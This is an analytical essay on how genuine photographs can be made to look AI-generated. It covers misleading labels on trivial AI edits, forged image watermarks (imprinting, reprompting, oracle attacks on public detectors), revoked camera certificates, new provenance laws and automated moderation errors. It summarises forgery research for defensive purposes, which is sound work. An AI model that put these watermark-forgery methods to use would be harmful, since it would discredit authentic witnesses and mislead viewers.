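An attacker can make a real photograph read as AI-generated in two ways. The first is to make a trivial change with an AI tool. The tool records the change accurately, but a platform shortens the record to "AI-generated", which is misleading. The second is to forge an AI company's watermark on a photograph that the company's tools never made or edited. Better cryptography can help against forged watermarks, but it can only confirm the record of a trivial edit, because that record is accurate.

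### An accurate record of a trivial edit

Suppose a photograph shows a policeman beating a protester, and someone uses an AI tool to erase a paper cup from the pavement. The tool adds a watermark and a signed manifest, both of which correctly record the use of AI. The evidence of the beating is intact, but a checking tool that reads only the watermark may report that the picture is AI-generated or modified, and viewers can't tell that the edit only removed a paper cup.

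Young and colleagues describe this kind of attack in their first scenario, "Authentic Faked as AI". To counter it, they advise verification sites to mark where the picture was edited and, when possible, to show a thumbnail of the original. They also want social media platforms to let users download the complete manifest, since a crowded feed has little room for such details.

If they saw the original beside the edited version, most viewers would realise that the cup is irrelevant. But the size of an edit doesn't reliably show how much it matters. Whoever doctored the photograph of Donald Trump changed only the faces of the agents around him. Young and colleagues accept that it is difficult in practice to separate minor touch-ups from edits that change a picture's meaning, and they leave that judgement to the viewer.

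Misleading records also arise without an attacker. In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts when it detected standard signals of AI use in the file. Photographers, including the former White House photographer Pete Souza, complained that the label appeared on real photographs. Meta said retouching tools had added the signals after minor edits, and in July it changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu if an image had only been edited with AI. The new wording was more accurate, but viewers still couldn't tell from it what the AI had done.

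Some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically, as Young and colleagues note, so a photographer may sincerely deny using AI and be mistaken. A critic can then make an honest person look like a liar by producing the file's record of the touch-ups.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that the label itself is the problem. A watermark doesn't weaken in proportion to later human work, and it contains no information about whether the content is true. They would keep watermarks for detecting large-scale automated activity, such as spam and bot networks, and elsewhere rely on people to explain how they made a work. Such explanations would suit a newspaper with a reputation to protect, but they help less with an anonymous protest photograph, because the person best placed to explain the edit may be in hiding.

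Platforms also display the same information differently. Young and colleagues posted an AI-generated image with a manifest on several of them. LinkedIn displayed a provenance icon automatically, while their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube begin with the user choosing to disclose the use of AI. Viewers who use several of these services can hardly learn what a label or its absence means.

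### Which results deserve confidence

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker might find if a company created and signed an image on secure servers and protected it with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint (a perceptual hash that the company stores to look up the image's origin). The manifest check has three possible outcomes, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each, which would make 75 combinations. The researchers list 60 that attacks and errors could produce, and rate 20 of them as high-confidence.

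| What the checker finds | High-confidence combinations |
|---|---|
| A manifest attached to the file, whose cryptographic hash matches the content | 16 |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, whose cryptographic hash matches the content | 4 |
| A fingerprint that leads to a stored manifest, with no confirmation from the other two methods | 0 |

In all 20 combinations, an exact cryptographic match proves that the content has not changed since the company signed it. The checker uses the watermark only to find the manifest. In two of the four combinations that depend on the watermark, the file has a manifest that doesn't match, perhaps because somebody replaced the original, and the checker uses the watermark to find the right one.

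Fingerprints alone never provide high confidence, because different pictures can share a fingerprint and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. The researchers still consider fingerprints useful to forensic investigators, and as a cross-check when someone may have forged a watermark.

Their ranking is stricter than their own reasoning requires in one situation. Suppose a file has lost its manifest. If a watermark leads to a stored manifest with a matching cryptographic hash, they rate the result high-confidence even when the fingerprint check is unavailable. If a fingerprint leads to such a manifest and the watermark check is unavailable, they give the result their lowest rating. The matching hash proves the content is identical in both cases, so how the manifest was found should make no difference. This matters little in practice, because most copies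 in circulation are not exact.

High confidence also applies only to the integrity of the record, so a checker could have high confidence in the record of the erased paper cup. The photograph's reputation would then depend entirely on how the checker displayed that record.

That record is easy to lose. When a platform recompresses the photograph and discards its manifest, it also discards the details about the cup, but the watermark usually survives. A checker may still use the watermark to find the stored manifest, but the hashes no longer match. Young and colleagues rate this result as low-confidence and recommend that public tools not show it. A tool that reports every watermark would still label the photograph as AI-edited without being able to show the edit.

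### Watermarks forged onto genuine pictures

A watermark can be robust without being secure. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as surviving changes to the image, and security as protection against forgery and misuse. Robustness can make a forgery worse, because a forged mark that survives compression stays on a genuine photograph as it spreads.

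Much of the recent research concerns watermarks that generators add while creating an image. Many generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into an image. The company running the generator can hide a mark in that noise, and its detector later reconstructs the noise from the finished image. But outsiders can also estimate the noise with a similar model of their own.

*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forgeries that exploit this. In reprompting, the forger creates a new picture that carries the mark. In imprinting, the forger transfers the mark to an existing picture while keeping its appearance, so imprinting is the one that threatens genuine photographs. Either forgery requires only a single marked image from the company's service, without the secret key or access to the detector.

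| Watermark | Attacker's access | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading | Many marked images | The hidden pattern leaks because the scheme reuses it |
| PRC and Gaussian Shading++ | One marked image and a similar model | Imprinting and reprompting both succeed |
| SemBind, designed to resist forgery | One marked image and the company's own model | The detector accepts up to 55.0% of imprinted and 46.2% of reprompted forgeries |

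The SemBind figures come from tests on MS-COCO, a standard research collection of images. They are the worst results among the tested settings, and they depend on the attacker having the company's own model. That is realistic if the company publishes its model but not if it keeps the model secret.

Forgers also face a trade-off between transferring the watermark and preserving the picture. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically and concludes that it fundamentally limits how faithful a forgery can be. The limit gives news photographs some protection, because someone trying to discredit one needs the forgery to pass as the original. That protection may not be enough on a phone screen, where people rarely notice slight damage.

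*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) reports forgeries against BitMark, a watermark meant to help AI companies keep synthetic pictures out of their training data. Outsiders can transfer BitMark to unrelated images, and in one example the detector classifies a real photograph of a poison frog as AI-generated. BitMark resists removal, but its designers also want it to remain detectable in the output of later models trained on marked pictures. The study finds that the detector can't recognize the watermark in that output and still reject forgeries.

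The same study suggests that people might forge the mark onto their own work. A photographer could do this to get AI companies to leave the pictures out of their training data. The mark could later discredit the photographer's genuine work, since a detector can't show why someone added it.

Manifests are harder to forge than watermarks, because an attacker can't produce another party's signature without the key. But an attacker can remove a photograph's manifest and sign a new one that calls the picture synthetic. Young and colleagues suggest that a shared store of dated manifests could let a checker recover the photographer's earlier record. This would protect only people who had already signed their pictures. Visible marks, such as an "AI" logo in the corner, are even less secure, because anyone can paste one onto a real picture.

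Someone can also make a photograph of today's event look old by changing the date in its unsigned metadata. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools ignore unsigned metadata or clearly distinguish it from signed records.

### Google's threat model and its public detector

Google adds SynthID's image watermark after the generator finishes, so the experiments on marks hidden in noise don't directly apply to it. Gowal and colleagues prepared for forgery as well as removal, since a forger might want to attribute incriminating content to someone else. The attacker may have anything from ordinary access through a public service to a full copy of the model, and may also have pairs of images with and without the mark, which make attacks much easier.

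Google mainly aims to make black-box attacks computationally infeasible at scale, which Gowal and colleagues consider more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the model. They therefore test SynthID against stronger attacks than they expect in practice. They also train the system to tie each mark to the content of its picture, so the mark is less likely to work on a different picture.

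This kind of aim suits a company worried about millions of forgeries. It is less reassuring for someone with one important photograph, because an attacker who lacks the resources to repeat an attack a million times may still have enough to do it once.

To counter forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest storing a compact description of each generated image. The checker would then accept a mark only if the picture also resembled something Google had generated. A photograph with a forged mark should fail this test. The photograph with the erased paper cup would pass, because Google's tool did produce the edited version. To limit storage costs, Google might also keep the descriptions only for a limited time, after which the test would no longer work.

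Gowal and colleagues noted that wider access to a watermarking system helps attackers. When they wrote, only trusted testers could check images for the mark, but Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to identify content from Google's AI and from partners' tools. Romero reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026) that it will also cover Apple's models "soon".

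A public detector lets journalists and ordinary users check pictures for themselves. It also lets an attacker submit altered pictures and learn from the results, which security researchers call an oracle attack. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards before making a detector public, such as using several watermarks or unique keys. A company can also limit how many pictures each person may check.

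Two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the detector had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said this was wrong, but an app may have used AI without their knowledge. Still, Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that the tool was at least partly at fault, and there is no sign of an attack.

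Google can make such repairs fairly quickly. Gowal and colleagues explain that a company can update its decoder at any time, whereas changes to the encoder don't affect marked pictures already in circulation. But updating the decoder doesn't remove screenshots people have already taken of a wrong result.

### Watermarks that expose a forgery

When a detector only rejects a forged mark, it treats the picture like any unmarked one, and the company doesn't learn that somebody is attacking its system. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Tripwire-WM, which is designed to report forgeries as well as reject them.

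Tripwire-WM hides a short description of the generated picture in a part of the noise that existing watermarks leave unused. If a forger copies the mark to another picture, the description goes with it. For example, the detector might find a valid mark describing a cat on a photograph of a protest. The company can also use the detector to identify which generated picture the mark was copied from.

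The detector has four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Watermarked | The mark is valid and its description fits the picture |
| Unwatermarked | There is no mark |
| Unverified | There is a mark, but heavy processing has made the description impossible to check |
| Forged | The mark is valid but belongs to a different picture |

On MS-COCO, the detector accepted none of the imprinted forgeries and reported all of them, even when the attacker had the company's own model. It accepted at most 1.8 percent of the reprompted forgeries and still recognised at least 99 percent of genuinely marked images. Separate forgery detectors did much worse. One caught no more than 24.0 percent of the reprompted forgeries and raised false alarms on at least 96.8 percent of genuinely marked images that had been blurred.

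These results assume that the attacker can't query the detector and doesn't know the trained network that produces the descriptions. A public detector would violate the first assumption. The scheme also can't protect photographs against marks copied from images that a company generated before adopting it.

The name of the fourth verdict, "forged", could mislead people. It refers to the watermark, but a reader who sees it beneath a photograph of a protest will probably think it describes the photograph. A platform would need to explain that someone had tried to make the picture look AI-generated. Even then, the verdict would not prove the picture genuine, since a forger could put one company's watermark on another company's synthetic image.

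Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, approach the problem from the other side and try to make a public detector safe. When a company makes its detector public, a forger can keep adjusting a picture until the detector accepts it. PP-Mark, which they presented in October 2026, therefore requires a receipt as well as a mark. The receipt contains a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the company added the mark with its secret key but doesn't reveal the key. An image I with a receipt R passes the full check only if

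score(I) ≥ τ and R is a valid proof for I,

where the score measures how strongly the mark is present and τ is the detection threshold. A forger might raise the score, but Ko and Kim prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an outsider without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid receipt for a forgery. The guarantee ends if the key leaks.

Checking the score takes 0.72 seconds, and Ko and Kim estimate that issuing a receipt would take 17 seconds. A company could reuse the receipt for identical copies, but not for compressed ones, because the proof covers the exact pixels. The score alone still works after common kinds of compression, but people relying on it have to trust that the company added the mark.

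Suppose a platform labels a picture as AI-generated only if it passes a full check. The platform would not mislabel a photograph with a forged mark, but it would miss every AI-generated picture that somebody had recompressed without obtaining a new receipt. If it relied on the score alone, it would catch more AI-generated pictures but lose the strongest protection for real ones.

Neither Tripwire-WM nor PP-Mark would help in the case of the erased paper cup. If the AI tool used either scheme, the mark on the edited photograph would be valid, and the detector would correctly accept it.

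### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A platform can also compare a picture's manifest with its watermark. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, found that the public verification site Content Credentials Verify doesn't examine the watermark. They gave it the same AI-generated picture with two manifests. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when the manifest was honest, but described it as edited by a person when the manifest was misleading. Both times, it warned only that it didn't recognise the researchers' certificate.

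To close this gap, the researchers proposed a joint check in March 2026. They tested it on seven versions of 500 AI-generated pictures, 3,500 images in all. Some versions had no manifest, some had an accurate one, and some had one that left out the use of AI. The researchers compressed or cropped some pictures, or simulated a screenshot, before signing them. The check classified every image correctly.

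The watermark had 256 bits, and the check required three quarters of them, or 192, to be correct. An unmarked picture should match about 128 by chance. If the bits behaved like independent coin flips, 192 matches would be eight standard deviations above that, so an accidental detection would be extremely unlikely. Gowal and colleagues warn that watermark bits usually don't behave like fair coin flips, so they calibrate their detector on real images. Calculations of chance matches also don't account for a watermark that someone added deliberately.

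All 500 original pictures were synthetic, so the perfect score doesn't show how the check would treat genuine photographs. The categories themselves suggest that it could misjudge some of them:

| Manifest | AI watermark | Researchers' category | Genuine photographs that could fall into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Absent | Silent zone | Most existing photographs |
| Missing or invalid | Present | Fragile provenance | An unsigned photograph with a forged mark |
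| Valid, no mention of AI | Absent | Authenticated content | A signed photograph without AI edits |
| Valid, mentions AI | Present | Verified synthetic | A photograph with a trivial AI edit |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Present | Authenticated fake | A signed photograph with a forged mark |

The last row is the most troubling. If an attacker forged a watermark onto a properly signed photograph and kept a valid manifest that didn't mention AI, the check would classify the photograph as an authenticated fake. Nemecek and colleagues treat the watermark as evidence of the picture's true origin, which was correct in their experiment because they had added every watermark themselves. A contradiction between the watermark and the manifest proves only that at least one of them is misleading.

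A forger can't add a watermark to a signed photograph and keep the original manifest valid, because changing the pixels breaks the cryptographic match. Someone would have to sign the altered version. If the photographer's signed copy is still available and has no watermark, investigators can conclude that somebody added the mark later.

A joint check therefore works better for choosing which pictures to investigate than for identifying fakes. When the signals conflict, a platform could withhold both labels and ask a person to look for earlier copies.

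### Photographs that lose their credentials

A genuine photograph can also lose the evidence in its favour. Software may strip the manifest, and a screenshot leaves it behind.

The manufacturer may also withdraw the certificate behind a camera's signature. Nikon launched its Authenticity Service for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for news organisations and others who need high trust, and confirmed a fault on 4 September. The photographer Adam Horshack had discovered that a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode let users get a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He later got a Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

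Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told customers by email that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied to authentic photographs as well as the fake pug image. Nikon couldn't invalidate only the fakes' credentials, because signatures made through the flaw looked the same as any others.

Withdrawing the certificates was the right decision, because a signature that could have been added to any image doesn't prove that an image is authentic. But a photographer who had used the new feature to document a police raid on 1 September lost that proof through no fault of their own. A viewer who sees the word "invalid" may not realize that the withdrawal doesn't indicate the photograph is synthetic.

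Withdrawing the certificates also didn't stop the fakes completely. PetaPixel reported that the available checking tools didn't check for withdrawn certificates by default, so they still validated Horshack's images. The images failed when someone turned that check on. heise's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites also still accepted the falsified pictures. Even after the service was suspended, cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing new images unless their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

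The same authentic photograph could therefore pass on one site and fail on another. Someone who wanted to discredit it could publish only the failed result, much as people have done with AI detectors. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used verification tool to make it check for withdrawn certificates by default. That would remove the inconsistency, but these authentic photographs would then fail everywhere.

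### The burden on people without provenance

The most serious objection to provenance systems is that they could harm people who can't use them. The human rights group WITNESS, which Young and colleagues cite, has warned of a digital divide between content with provenance and content without it. A witness to an atrocity may have an old phone or no internet connection, or may fear that a signed record will help the authorities identify them. If the public comes to expect credentials, people will be less likely to believe that witness, even if nobody attacks the picture.

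A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose half the pictures of an event are genuine, and no fake has a valid manifest. If a share s of the genuine pictures have one, the chance that a picture without a manifest is genuine is

(1 − s) ÷ (2 − s).

When 5 percent of genuine pictures have manifests, the chance that a picture without one is genuine is 49 percent, so a missing manifest is almost no evidence of fakery. When 90 percent have them, the chance falls to 9 percent. A viewer who knew that a witness's phone couldn't sign pictures should still put the chance at 50 percent, because the missing manifest would then be no evidence. But viewers rarely know what phone a stranger was using. As provenance becomes more successful, doubting people who don't have it looks more reasonable, and an inference that is sound only on average does them more harm.

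Young and colleagues share much of this concern, but some of their recommendations are in tension. They want public tools to show only high-confidence results, which protects viewers from misleading signals. They also write that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against claims that real media is fake. Taken together, these positions mean that tools would show no result for an unsigned photograph, and there would be no reliable way to rebut a claim that it is fake. Young and colleagues suggest that tools may later need to show an explicit notice when they can't determine a picture's provenance, and that viewers may need other evidence, particularly for recordings of human rights abuses.

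According to Young and colleagues, current Android phones and iPhones can protect the signing software from other apps and from the phone's owner, while personal computers are much harder to secure. A modern phone could therefore produce a fairly trustworthy signature even offline, if its maker offered the feature. They call for wide access to such devices, including in places with unreliable internet.

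Another obstacle is that newer versions of the C2PA standard may give a cheap phone a low security grade. C2PA has not yet decided how platforms should display these grades, and some platforms may not show manifests with low ones. An eyewitness's correctly signed photograph could then appear to have no credentials.

Better access would not make photographers less afraid. The standard doesn't require them to name themselves, and Young and colleagues want lawmakers to treat privacy as a critical part of any provenance law. But a file that records the time and the camera model may be enough to worry someone whose phone the police could search. Removing the manifest is then a sensible precaution, like obscuring a body in a war photograph. Both protect someone, but they also make the picture easier to dismiss.

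## What follows when software acts on these signals without people

A viewer who doubts the label on a photograph can look for another copy or ask who took it. Software that labels, hides or removes pictures usually acts on the signal alone, so attacks on genuine media may become more serious as software takes over more of these decisions. The argument has four premises:

1. Software makes more and more decisions about media by reading hashes, manifests and watermarks.
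2. People can turn these signals against genuine media.
3. The software has no independent way to check whether a signal is right.
4. Other systems copy its errors.

If all four premises hold, one false signal can get a genuine picture removed from many services before anyone looks at it. Experiments and real cases show that people can use the signals against genuine media. The other three premises are only partly true, and the most doubtful is that software cannot check the signals.

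### What the law makes software do

Three sets of laws that took effect in 2026 or will do so soon add to the matching and marking that software does:

| Law | Dates | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States | 19 May 2026 | Services that host users' posts | Remove intimate images that someone shared without consent, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request |
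| AI Transparency Act, California | August 2026 for AI companies, January 2027 for large platforms, January 2028 for camera makers | All three groups | AI companies and camera makers add hidden marks, and platforms detect them and show users the results |
| AI Act, European Union | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Companies that provide AI systems | Mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-made |

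Of these, only the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove anything. It covers real and AI-made images, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. The FTC's announcement (2026) confirmed the 48-hour limit. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what a valid request needs: a signature from the person shown or their representative, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details.

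None of these is proof, so a false request could succeed in the same way as a false copyright complaint. A human reviewer would reject a request to remove a picture of a protest march, but might hesitate over a genuine photograph of guards stripping a prisoner. The FTC's guidance for businesses lists a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation and describes no way for the person who posted the picture to object. A platform that wrongly ignored 100 valid requests could owe $5.3 million, so removing a picture is cheaper when the platform is unsure.

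However, the Act does not require platforms to use perceptual hashes. A cryptographic hash is enough to find identical copies, and nobody can feasibly give an unrelated picture the same hash. Two days is also long enough for a person to look at the image. The greater risk is that platforms may go beyond the legal minimum. Orrick notes that parts of the duty to look for copies remain uncertain, and a cautious company may respond by matching more loosely.

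California's rules for platforms apply to social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must detect provenance data and show whether it identifies a picture as coming from a camera or as "generated or substantially altered" by AI. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), does not require them to remove a picture or show it to fewer people. It also excuses them from acting on data that does not follow a widely adopted standard. Microsoft's researchers fear that platforms will have to pass on insecure metadata, and this exemption only partly addresses that concern, because Exif also follows a published standard and anyone can edit it.

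A second Californian law, SB 1000, changed the rules for AI companies in September 2026. Under the text CalMatters publishes, a hidden mark must now show whether the AI system created the picture or only altered it. Cropping, resizing, sharpening and colour changes need no mark. Erasing a paper cup from a pavement is not an exception, so a tool that did this would have to mark the photograph as altered. That is more accurate than "AI-generated", but platforms may still use one label for both, because their own duty groups generated and substantially altered pictures together. The Act does not define how much alteration is substantial.

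The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, and the changes entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. CADE Project's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August* says that people and companies who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose them.

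The EU exempts tools that assist with editing and do not substantially change the picture. Erasing the cup might qualify, and the same edit would then need a mark in California but not in the EU. The EU had still not finished its common technical standards for marking and detection on the day the extended deadline passed, as *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported.

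Under these laws, far more pictures will carry marks and far more services will have to read them, which supports the first premise. But apart from the 48-hour rule, the laws lead to labels. Each platform still decides whether its software also hides or deletes a picture because of a mark, and whether people review it. Meta has already handed about half of its review requests to language models, though no law required it to.

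### Scanning on users' devices

End-to-end encryption prevents hash matching on a company's servers. Police and child safety groups therefore asked companies to stop extending encryption until the companies had another way to detect abuse images. In 2021 Apple and a group of academics separately proposed systems that would report a picture from an encrypted service only if it matched a hash on a list.

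Scheffler and Mayer recount that the academics had reservations about their own design and that Apple eventually did too. Civil liberties groups feared that governments would press companies to search for other kinds of material. Users would have had trouble noticing, since the lists are secret and they cannot easily verify that the software looks only for what the company claims. Scheffler and Mayer endorsed no particular design in their 2023 survey.

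If a hash bank is poisoned, the author and readers of a public post may notice its removal and complain, but a phone's owner may never find out that the phone has reported a private picture. Hooda and colleagues note that if a system that scans pictures on phones also reports users' identities, an attacker who has poisoned the bank can learn who was at a particular place.

Scheffler and Mayer describe systems that would avoid this because the phone checks the content and tells only its user, much as a spam filter does. If the software wrongly flagged a photographer's own picture of a protest, she could dismiss the warning, and she knows better than any reviewer what the picture shows. But an offender could dismiss the warning too, so this design does little for the police and child safety groups who asked for scanning. It suits problems such as spam and scams, where the user wants the help.

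### Lawmakers knew that marks could be wrong

California knew the marks were weak when it adopted its labelling rules. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledge in *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis for legislators, that authentic content can be incorrectly marked as AI-made, and that someone could then post it to "create confusion and sow discord". They summarise the state's plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying the labels.

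The timetable puts genuine photographs at a disadvantage. Platforms must start displaying marks in January 2027, but camera makers only have to add marking to models they first produce for sale from January 2028, and people will keep older phones for years after that. In the meantime, most genuine photographs will have no mark to support them, but a false mark can still count against one.

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, says in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) that some marking methods cannot yet withstand spoofing. He adds that visible labels suggest that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content is authentic, "regardless of whether either inference is warranted". The bill therefore dropped the rule that AI companies must offer users a visible label. But from January platforms will have to show clearly what the hidden marks contain,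 so many viewers will draw the same inferences from the platforms' labels.

The laws do protect photographs with trivial edits in one way, by barring platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, as far as this is technically feasible. This gives a viewer or a program a better chance of learning that, for example, an AI tool only erased a cup.

### Can a second model catch the mistake?

A capable vision model, an AI system that interprets pictures, can distinguish two different images whose hashes collide, as CLIP did in Roboflow's test. It can also examine every match before the platform acts, which human reviewers often can't. This is a strong objection to the argument from automation. Although language models have improved the programs that produce forced matches and crafted bank entries, better AI could also make those attacks less dangerous.

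A vision model that checks each match would catch most collisions, provided the platform runs the check and the model is robust. NeuralHash inherited the known weaknesses of image-recognition networks, and a vision model may share some of them, so its check is less independent than a person's. An imperfect check on every match is still better than none, and for a platform like Meta, which has removed matching videos automatically, the alternative is often no review at all.

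But the check works because the question is what the picture shows. Other attacks raise questions that the picture may not answer:

| Attack | What the checker must find out | Can it tell from the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced match | Whether the picture shows forbidden material | Usually |
| Crafted bank entry | Whether the upload shows the same thing as the entry | Yes, if it has both images |
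| Misjudged bank entry | Whether the entry breaks a rule | Sometimes, if it judges the entry afresh |
| Near-duplicate fake | Which version is genuine | Often not |
| Forged watermark | Whether the company's tool made or edited the picture | Not reliably |
| False ownership claim | Who made or owns the recording | No |

A model that spots the difference between two near-duplicates must still work out which one is authentic. Shown both versions of the Trump photograph, it would notice that the Secret Service agents smile in only one. It might guess that the smiling version is the fake, because people rarely smile during a shooting. That guess would be right, but news photographs are often valuable because they show something unlikely. If a forger edited the surprising detail out of a real photograph, a checker that prefers the more plausible version would favour the forgery.

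A platform could also use a detector, a model that looks for traces of AI generation. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* gives figures from the study by Young and colleagues. Commercial detectors can reach about 95 percent accuracy when nobody is trying to fool them, while free tools scored below 70 percent. Attacks can push some detectors below 30 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent that random guessing would score on a test with equal numbers of real and AI-made pictures.

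Even 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds when most pictures are genuine. Suppose people upload a million pictures, of which 100,000 are AI-made, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds:

| Result | 95% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made pictures flagged | 95,000 | 70,000 |
| Genuine pictures flagged | 45,000 | 270,000 |
| Genuine share of all flagged pictures | 32% | 79% |

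About a third of the pictures the better detector flags are genuine, so a platform that removed every flagged picture would take down 45,000 authentic ones even without an attack. The detector is more useful as a second opinion. If a watermark suggests that a picture is AI-generated but a good detector finds no sign of AI, the platform can withhold the label and ask a person to look. Young and colleagues also warn that the better a detector performs, the more people trust it, so its remaining errors do more damage. They are mainly concerned about fakes that a good detector misses, but people are also more likely to believe such a detector when it wrongly flags an eyewitness's picture.

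A detector of AI traces can't identify every doctored picture, because people can alter photographs without AI. Finding AI traces also doesn't settle whether the main thing a picture shows is real.

An AI agent that can search the web has a better chance of handling near-duplicates correctly, because it can look for the earliest copy, the photographer's account and pictures from other angles. Journalists used other recordings to confirm the scene in the Tehran morgue. In the first hours after an event, though, the agent may find little, and some of what it finds may be wrong. For example, an agent that relied on the OECD's incident monitor would repeat the monitor's false verdict on the war photograph of October 2023.

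Watermark detectors will also become easier for agents to use. SB 1000 requires each AI company to provide a free checking tool that other software can use directly, though the company may limit access to protect the system or prevent misuse. An agent that uses the tool gets only the company's reading. It needs the company's generation records or an earlier copy of the picture for independent evidence that the mark belongs there.

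Ownership is even harder to determine, because a recording of a police raid looks the same whoever filmed it. Software can still examine the claimant. In the Azerbaijani case, a simple program could have noticed the shared email address, and an agent might have followed the links to the real publishers. But if two people have copies of a video and both claim to have filmed it, the agent needs evidence such as the original file or a witness.

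Software therefore has some independent way to check for collisions, but little to resolve disputes about authenticity and ownership. If platforms add vision models to their matching systems, forced matches will become less useful to attackers, and near-duplicate fakes and false claims will become relatively more attractive.

### The wrongful bans at Meta

When the automatic checks fail, the person affected has to appeal. In 2025 Meta wrongly suspended thousands of Instagram and Facebook accounts for supposed child exploitation, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users*. People lost photographs and business data, and some feared the police would come. Meta acknowledged some errors but denied that the problem was widespread. It overturned some bans after journalists intervened.

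These bans are not known to have resulted from attacks, and hash matching may not have caused them. The OECD says only that Meta's automated moderation was responsible, which may also include models that classify new pictures, text or behaviour. The OECD's summary is machine-written, so its details may be unreliable. It also omits the total number of bans for child exploitation, so the error rate can't be calculated, and thousands of wrongful bans could be a small share of that total.

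The bans are better evidence about appeals, because users would not have needed journalists if Meta's ordinary process had worked for everyone. The claim on Samantha Shokin's folk song likewise ended only after a reporter intervened. People who can interest a newspaper in their case have an extra chance of correction, which an unknown witness in a country with few independent journalists usually lacks.

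A ban also does more damage than a removal. If a platform deletes one photograph of a shooting, the photographer can post another or explain what happened, but closing the account takes away the earlier pictures, the audience and perhaps the only public way to object. An attack that leads software to suspect child abuse may therefore silence a witness even if the original photograph has already spread.

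### How errors travel between systems

One platform's mistake under the Take It Down Act could also spread to others. The FTC advises platforms to hash the images they remove to prevent re-uploads. It also suggests sharing the hashes with StopNCII for adults or NCMEC's Take It Down service for minors, so that other platforms can block the same images. This spares victims from reporting the same picture to dozens of sites. But if the first platform removed a genuine news photograph after a false request, the shared hash could block it on services that never received a request.

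Companies are also rapidly moving beyond hashes to share web addresses, usernames and other identifiers, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Content Moderation, Human Rights Due Diligence, and Government Demands* (2025). If one picture is wrongly flagged, the person who posted it could then be affected on other services, even where they had posted something else. The group expects such errors to harm Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages more, and it warns that signals collected for one purpose may gradually be used for others.

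How far an error spreads depends on whether the receiving services make their own decisions. Suppose ten services receive the same false entry, and each has a reviewer who would miss the mistake one time in ten. If the reviewers decide independently, the chance that all ten services remove the photograph is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose all ten services use the same vision model, which also misses one mistake in ten. On average, one service in ten still removes the picture, but the services now all make the same decision, so the chance that it disappears from all of them is 1 in 10. That chance matters more than the average to someone trying to suppress a picture, because one service that keeps it up may be enough for the public to see it. The chance is higher than 1 in 10 if attackers deliberately choose pictures that the model misreads.

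Real services fall between these extremes, because human reviewers can share a prejudice or follow the same bad rule, and companies may use different models. Still, the example shows that comparing error counts leaves out part of the risk. Meta reports that its models make 13 percent fewer errors than people, but a model could do that and still make the same error everywhere.

Shared systems can also spread corrections. If ten services all followed the list operator's decisions, withdrawing one false entry would unblock the photograph on all of them, whereas ten independent decisions would require ten appeals. The Global Network Initiative suggests that companies require human review for high-risk signals and monitor automatically for anomalies. For example, a hash that suddenly matched posts from thousands of unconnected accounts would be worth checking.

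A correction works only if the recording still exists. The Global Network Initiative warns that removed content may be impossible to recover, even when it has value as evidence. A service can delete an entry from its hash bank in seconds, but this will not restore a video if the service has also deleted the only copy, such as one that a witness uploaded before losing their phone.
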